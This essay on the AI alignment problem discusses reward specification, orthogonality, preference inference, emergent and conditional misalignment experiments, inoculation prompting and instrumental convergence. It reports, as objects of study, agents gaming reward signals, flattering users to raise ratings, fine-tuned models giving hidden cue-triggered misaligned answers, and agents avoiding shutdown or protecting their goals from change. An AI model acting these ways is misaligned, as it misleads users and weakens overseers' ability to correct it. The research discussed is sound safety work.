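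Silver and Sutton describe, for example, AlphaProof, a mathematics program that began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system. The system checks whether each step follows, so it measures very nearly what a mathematician wants when looking for a valid proof of a precisely stated theorem.

Most of an artificial agent's other signals are less closely tied to what anyone wants. A carbon dioxide reading indicates how much of the gas is in the air, but not whether there should be more or less of it. An agent working on global warming should try to lower the amount, while an agent running a commercial greenhouse could use the same kind of sensor but might try to raise the amount, because the gas helps tomatoes grow.

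Silver and Sutton do not claim that the environment supplies the goal. In the approach they sketch, the user states an aim such as "improve my fitness", and a neural network selects and combines signals to suit it. The weights it chooses can change the best advice completely. Suppose the reward is

r = a × (thousands of steps) + b × (hours of sleep)

and a late walk would add 3,000 steps but cost an hour of sleep. If a and b are both 1, the walk changes the reward by +2, so the agent should recommend it. If b is 4, the change is −1 and the agent should advise against it. The user's tracker would give the same readings either way.

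Steven Byrnes takes the objection further in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), arguing that even a well-chosen signal has to be measured. If "steps taken" means steps registered on a wearable tracker, an agent could raise its reward by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker. If "sleep" means lying unconscious, drugging the user would count. Even if the tracker counts only steps the user really takes, an agent with enough power could force him to exercise without end. Somebody therefore has to choose which signals count, how to measure them and what the agent may not do to improve them.

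Byrnes admits that these examples simplify the proposal. Silver and Sutton would also let users report how satisfied they are, and use those reports to correct the reward function over time. A user whose tracker was on a paint shaker would presumably complain. But satisfaction is another signal that somebody has to choose and measure. An agent might raise satisfaction ratings by flattering the user, and a satisfied user may not notice harm that takes years to appear or falls on somebody else.

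Byrnes also doubts that such signals would make an agent care about people at all. He gives the example of watching a man named Ahmed queue for ice cream. A person without social instincts learns only that queuing is possible and leads to ice cream, whereas most people also feel some urge to do what others do. He thinks human reward functions contain social drives that produce this urge, and that nobody yet knows how to write an equivalent for a machine. He therefore expects a powerful agent trained on heart rates and exam results to be indifferent to its users' lives, whatever it learns about them.

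This is a prediction about future agents that get nearly all their behaviour from reinforcement learning. Byrnes excludes the language models of 2025, which in his view took most of their tendencies from human writing. He also accepts that developers can for now correct a badly behaved agent by changing its reward and retraining it. He thinks this will stop working once agents can anticipate the correction and plan around it. His examples show that a reward function can favour something its designer would hate, but they don't show what an agent trained on that function would come to value.

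The proposal has the same structure as the outer search for an optimal reward. Silver and Sutton describe two levels of optimisation, with the user's feedback as the top-level goal and the grounded signals as the reward below it. User feedback takes the place of fitness, and it can select between reward functions only by what the agent has already done. If the agent never had a chance to take the tracker during those months, the user's satisfaction would not show what the agent might do with a paint shaker.

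## Specifying human goals for artificial agents

The argument about animals' first values suggests that a designer who can't find the right signals to reward can't rely on a clever machine to pick up human values from the people around it. If observation alone can't tell a learner what to care about, an agent will not come to share human values merely by being capable and living among us. It could still come to share them if something in its design or training disposed it to.

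In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) give the example of a household robot that cooks for a family. The robot correctly works out that the family pet is nutritious and serves it for dinner. A smarter robot would probably notice that the family loves the pet, but that would not stop it unless it already gave the family's feelings some weight.

### Intelligence and final goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal, a claim he calls the orthogonality thesis. A final goal is something an agent seeks for its own sake, and intelligence here means skill at achieving goals, whatever they are. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any person, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. To do so, it turns all matter, including people, into paperclips.

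Sarma and Hay point out that goals and abilities are not completely independent, because a machine that sorts family photographs needs computer vision but not algebra. The thesis also concerns what is possible, so someone could accept it and still expect most highly capable machines to be moral. The philosopher Peter Railton supports this expectation by suggesting that learning to respond to the ethically important features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other. He cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon add that people can ask whether their goals are sensible, so a superintelligence should be able to do so too.

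The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, replies that these arguments are about abilities, while the thesis is about goals. The paperclip maker might write better ethics papers than any human and know that people think it ought to stop. It would still have no motive to stop, and changing its goal would leave it with fewer paperclips.

People sometimes change their goals after thinking about them, which seems to count against this reply. Leonard Dung answers that the right comparison may be with basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody gives up through reflection. The example of hunger strikers gives his point some support, since they refuse food but still get hungry. He also accepts that humans and machines may differ in this respect.

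Another argument starts from moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. Olle Häggström points out that a superintelligence would know these truths if anyone could. He adds moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it. Together these views imply that a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. In a 2020 survey, about 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. The survey doesn't show how many hold both views, and realists are probably more likely than others to reject internalism.

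Leonard Dung thinks this argument misreads internalism, which is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. Suppose a professor of ethics gives excellent moral advice but feels no inclination to follow it. A strict internalist says she doesn't sincerely judge that she ought to do anything, perhaps because she uses "ought" without fully meaning it. By the same reasoning, a machine could say killing was wrong and still kill everyone, and internalism would imply only that the machine hadn't made a sincere moral judgement.

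Such a machine could surpass people at chemistry, persuasion and strategy even if it lacked moral knowledge. A realist could reply that without moral knowledge it isn't superintelligent, but that saves the conclusion by changing the definition.

Reinforcement learning offers some practical support for orthogonality. Engineers can train similar learning systems on very different reward functions, as long as the rewards are not too rare. Some game-playing agents have learned to collect points very effectively by moving in circles instead of playing the game as its designers intended. Nobody yet knows whether engineers could use such a wide range of rewards to train an agent that can handle most real-world tasks. If only some rewards produced that general ability, capability would put some limits on the goals an agent could have.

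### What behaviour leaves open

Designers could have a machine infer goals from what people do instead of writing the goals by hand, an approach called inverse reinforcement learning. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed that a machine should start out uncertain about human values and learn about them by watching human choices.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why watching is not enough. They describe a person with a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which represents how she turns wants into acts, including all her biases and weaknesses. Her policy π is what she does in each situation, and

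p(R) = π

A machine can observe a person's policy (π) but has to infer both the reward function (R) and the planner (p) that turns it into that policy. Any policy is compatible with any reward function, because a planner could produce the same policy whatever the rewards were.

Suppose a man chooses cake over fruit and steps around a dung pat rather than in it. At least four explanations fit this behaviour.

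| What he wants | How he chooses | What a helpful machine should do |
|---|---|---|
| Cake and clean shoes | He picks what he wants most | Bring cake and clear the path |
| Fruit and dirty shoes | He picks what he wants least | Bring fruit and put dung in his way |
| Nothing | He acts from fixed habits | Nothing in particular |
| Good health and clean shoes | He picks well on the path but gives in to cake | Bring fruit and clear the path |

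Another person would find only the first and last explanations plausible, and even those two differ about dessert. More observation would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume the machine is given what the person would do in every situation.

Scientists often prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Reversing both what the man wants and how he chooses adds little more than two minus signs to the program, so the second explanation is about as simple as the first. The habit explanation needs only a list of his acts.

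The last explanation needs more information, such as how strongly cake tempts him and when. Real biases involve many such details. For example, people will pay more or less for something after thinking about an irrelevant number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A rule that favours short programs would therefore tend to reject explanations that people find reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the strange explanations are simple, but offer only informal arguments that the reasonable ones are complex.

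The mistakes could also be serious. Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best one for a given reward function. Whatever policy the machine chooses, at least one reward function it can't rule out gives that policy a regret of at least half the largest possible.

Yet people guess each other's goals every day and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions not learned from observation, which they call normative assumptions. This applies Hume's point to reading other people's values instead of acquiring one's own. The assumptions need not all be inborn or universal, since Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently.

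A machine may still be able to infer what people want, but only if someone supplies an assumption that the observations do not contain. A designer could tell the machine to assume that people usually get what they want when it is easy to get, which would rule out the man who longs for dirty shoes. Asking him what he wants would also help, but speaking is behaviour too, so the machine would have to assume that his answers are honest.

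### What language models learn from text

Language models seem to be a counterexample to the claim that machines won't acquire human values from their surroundings. Nobody has to write a list of disgusting things into them, because they learn from text, which, unlike a pasture, contains millions of statements about what is good or bad for a person. Text is also full of people's reactions. To predict what comes next in a story about a guest who finds a cockroach in her soup, a model has to capture that she will probably push the bowl away.

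A model can therefore learn a great deal about human valuations without human senses or a human gut. But predicting a valuation is different from acting on it. An entomologist can predict which dung pat a fly will choose without wanting to land on it. Similarly, a model trained only to predict text has to continue both a torturer's diary and a nurse's. The essay *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* compares such a model to a stage with many characters, each of which may act as if it wants to survive, though the model has no single survival instinct of its own.

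Developers then train the model further to act as one character, a helpful assistant, nearly all the time. The assistant's kindness comes partly from the text, which shows what kindness looks like, and partly from this further training, which selects for it. Language models are like the child who takes her values from other people, because both depend on a disposition to copy and on something that determines whom they copy.

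This still makes the argument about first values weaker in practice. Designers don't have to list everything people care about, because a model can learn most of it by imitating enough human writing. But they have to make sure that the model imitates the right people in the right situations, and recent experiments show that this is easy to get wrong.

### The same answers, different lessons

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues gave finished language models further training, called fine-tuning, on examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws without warning the user. Afterwards the models gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, they praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it was most pronounced in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in a Qwen model designed for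 coding.

Betley and colleagues then kept the same flawed code but changed the requests, so that users asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Models trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned. Since the assistant's answers were identical in both cases, the difference must have come from the requests. Betley and colleagues suggested that flawed code implies malice when the flaws are secret, but not when a teacher asked for them.

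Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that the educational version was less harmless than it had seemed. They asked the models eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and used other language models to judge the answers. GPT-4.1 trained on the educational examples gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions, but 7.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the experimenters presented the questions as material for a class. For GPT-4o, the figure was only 0.3 per cent.

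Mixing flawed code with ordinary helpful conversations also hid the problem. In that experiment, the cue was an instruction to format the answer as Python code. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1.

| Training examples | Misaligned answers to plain questions | Misaligned answers with a cue from training |
|---|---|---|
| Secure code | Almost none | Almost none |
| Flawed code that the user asked for | Almost none | 7.1% |
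| One-fifth flawed code, four-fifths helpful conversations | No more than about 2% | 31.2% |

The cues could be ordinary. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers when someone told it they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when they said they were bored on a fishing trip. It did as well as the original model on a standard test of truthfulness, so it had not simply lost its knowledge of what was true.

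Some researchers change the framing deliberately, a technique called inoculation prompting. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model learned to do both. When they added the line "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and left it out after training, the model answered in English but often still used capitals. When the added line was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish without the capitals.

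Tan and colleagues suggest that the added line makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change how it behaves elsewhere. They tested this by first teaching a smaller model to write in capitals when it was called Alice and in Spanish when it was called Bob. An inoculation that relied on one of these associations worked only after the model had learned that association. The same line in the same training examples can therefore affect two models differently, depending on what they have already learned.

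They also found that training a model to express odd but harmless tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, produced some emergent misalignment, while training it on popular tastes did not. Telling the model during training that it was a "malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the effect. A designer who looked only at the content of the examples would not have predicted the misalignment.

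The company Anthropic has used inoculation prompting to deal with reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in a test instead of doing the task. The prompt tells the model that such tricks are allowed. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic's researchers found much less emergent misalignment with this method in reinforcement learning, but wonder whether some remained hidden, as it had with the educational code. They are unsure because Anthropic's models learn from their own attempts, while most of the fine-tuning experiments used answers written by other models.

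To imitate this feature, they trained GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions that it had itself been instructed to produce. When the same instruction was present later, about 12 per cent of its answers to the open questions were misaligned, compared with about 22 per cent when it had trained on another model's false answers. With an instruction to give correct answers instead, the model trained on its own answers showed no misalignment. Training on its own answers evidently helped GPT-4.1, but did not reliably help another model, Qwen3-32B.

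These are mostly small, artificial experiments, and answers to odd questions are weak evidence about what a model would do if it could act. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) also notes that nobody has systematically explained why some trained behaviours spread widely and others did not. Still, the results are evidence against the simple view that training a behaviour installs the goal the designer had in mind. Leonard Dung suggests that an agent's reward function determines its final goal. For language models, at least, the effect of rewarding or demonstrating a behaviour also depends on its context and on what the model has already learned.

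### Energy, computing power and staying switched on

Some things may be useful to an agent whatever its goals. According to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, superintelligent agents with many different final goals would pursue similar intermediate goals. A machine that makes paperclips and one that looks for a cure for cancer could both benefit from more energy and computing power, and would achieve less if somebody switched them off. Electricity therefore comes closer than dung to meaning the same thing to every agent.

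A small calculation shows the reasoning. Suppose a machine can either switch itself off or carry on, and carrying on lets it choose among n further outcomes. If its goal ranks all the outcomes at random, the chance that carrying on leads to its favourite is

n ÷ (n + 1)

Carrying on is best for three-quarters of possible goals when it allows three further outcomes, and for 99 per cent when it allows 99. This holds even if the machine does not fear being switched off or value its own existence.

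However, the result depends on how we count outcomes. If we count being off in the laboratory, in the cellar and in a lorry as three outcomes, and a machine that carries on also has three, the proportion falls to half. Training also doesn't pick goals at random. Developers can try to build a machine that prefers to be off whenever its operator asks, and that goal is coherent even if few randomly chosen goals would resemble it.

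The case for convergence is strongest when an agent has a large, open-ended goal and can easily get more resources. A machine whose only goal is to translate one page gains nothing from a second power station or from still running next week.

In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) makes the stronger claim, based on animals, that any generally intelligent agent needs its own drives, rooted in self-preservation, to succeed in a complex and dangerous world. But a delivery robot has a reason to avoid lorries even if its only goal is to deliver parcels, because it can't deliver them if it is crushed. Like the simulated agents' penalty for thirst, a separate drive for self-preservation would mainly help a machine that learned slowly or planned badly.

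Being switched off also needn't mean to a machine what death means to an animal, because an operator can often restart the machine. Minai stresses that affordances depend on the agent, and he expects machines to have affordances so unlike ours that we may struggle to agree with them on values. He thinks the best developers can hope for is "bounded alignment", in which an agent's behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects.

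None of this would give machines human values. People need electricity too, so agents that sought it would have a reason to compete with us. They would also have a reason to protect their existing goals, since a paperclip maker that let its operators change its goal would make fewer paperclips. A mistake in specifying the goal would then become harder to correct as the agent became more capable.

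### Goals taken from human evolution

If designers have to supply starting values, they could use the ones evolution gave us. Sarma and Hay divide human values into three parts: values shared with other mammals, human thought, and several thousand years of culture. They propose that a machine should begin with a rough model of the mammalian part, based on Panksepp's seven emotional systems, and refine it by observing people.

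This would provide the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say is missing. A machine that assumed mammals care for their young would not have to consider the theory that parents are trying to harm their children and keep failing. It would also need fewer examples to learn what a particular family wanted, and so would have fewer chances to do damage while learning.

Sarma and Hay say much less about what to do when people's values conflict. They suggest that many conflicts are superficial. If one friend wants Indian food because it is spicy and the other wants Italian because he likes noodles, a Thai restaurant will satisfy both. Two families who want the same field have no such easy solution, and rage is one of the seven systems. Engineers who tried to build in concern for a "child" or a "friend" would also face the problem that Turner raised about trees.

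*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* goes further and defines human values as the preferences about outcomes that people evolved to have. Its author admits that the science is far from a complete account of these preferences, but thinks advanced machines could help finish it. The approach is attractive partly because evolutionary theory can explain some of people's mistakes as well as their preferences, as it does with their taste for sugar.

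But explaining the taste for sugar doesn't settle whether the machine should bring the cake. The essay considers whether a machine should respect the craving, the preferences people would have if they had evolved in a world full of sugar, or some compromise. It recommends something close to an older idea of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which the machine tries to work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. That standard comes from what people would endorse on reflection, not from natural selection.

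A commenter on the essay raises the more serious problem that evolved motives also include ambition, dominance and loyalty to one's own tribe, so a machine with copies of these motives could be very dangerous. The author replies that a machine should care about people's survival without caring about its own. This distinction is sensible because a machine can serve human values without sharing them, much as a vet can look after a cat without wanting to eat mice. Such a machine would not want power for itself, but it could still help some people to dominate others.

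The essay tries to deal with this by appealing to fairness, which evolved to help members of a group cooperate. Since people now trade worldwide, the author treats all of humanity as the group. The commenter answers that concern for everyone is a late and unusual development, and that evolutionary psychology is more likely to support favouring one's own tribe. The commenter has the better argument, because evolution may explain why people have a sense of fairness but doesn't determine how far they should extend it.

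Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, discuss arguments that a value's evolutionary origin can be a reason to doubt it. They adapt a thought experiment about a person who believes baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that somebody gave her a pill to make her believe it. Her belief may still be true, but she has lost her reason for holding it. Philosophers have used similar reasoning against favouring one's own group, wanting revenge on wrongdoers, and giving humans priority over other animals. If natural selection produced these values because they helped our ancestors reproduce, the fact that we hold them is no evidence that they are right.

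If this argument were applied to every value, designers would have no values left to give a machine, because selection also helped to produce kindness and love of children. Most people would keep those and give up some of the others. To do so, they have to judge some values by others, and they disagree about the results. Philosophers disagree about these arguments, and Dale and Saad do not claim that they all succeed.

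Machines might also apply such arguments themselves. If an agent first encountered them after training, its values could change in ways nobody had tested. Developers could try to prevent this by training it to accept only good arguments, such as one against prejudice towards outsiders. But Dale and Saad warn that the agent might extend that argument too far and conclude that friends and family don't matter.
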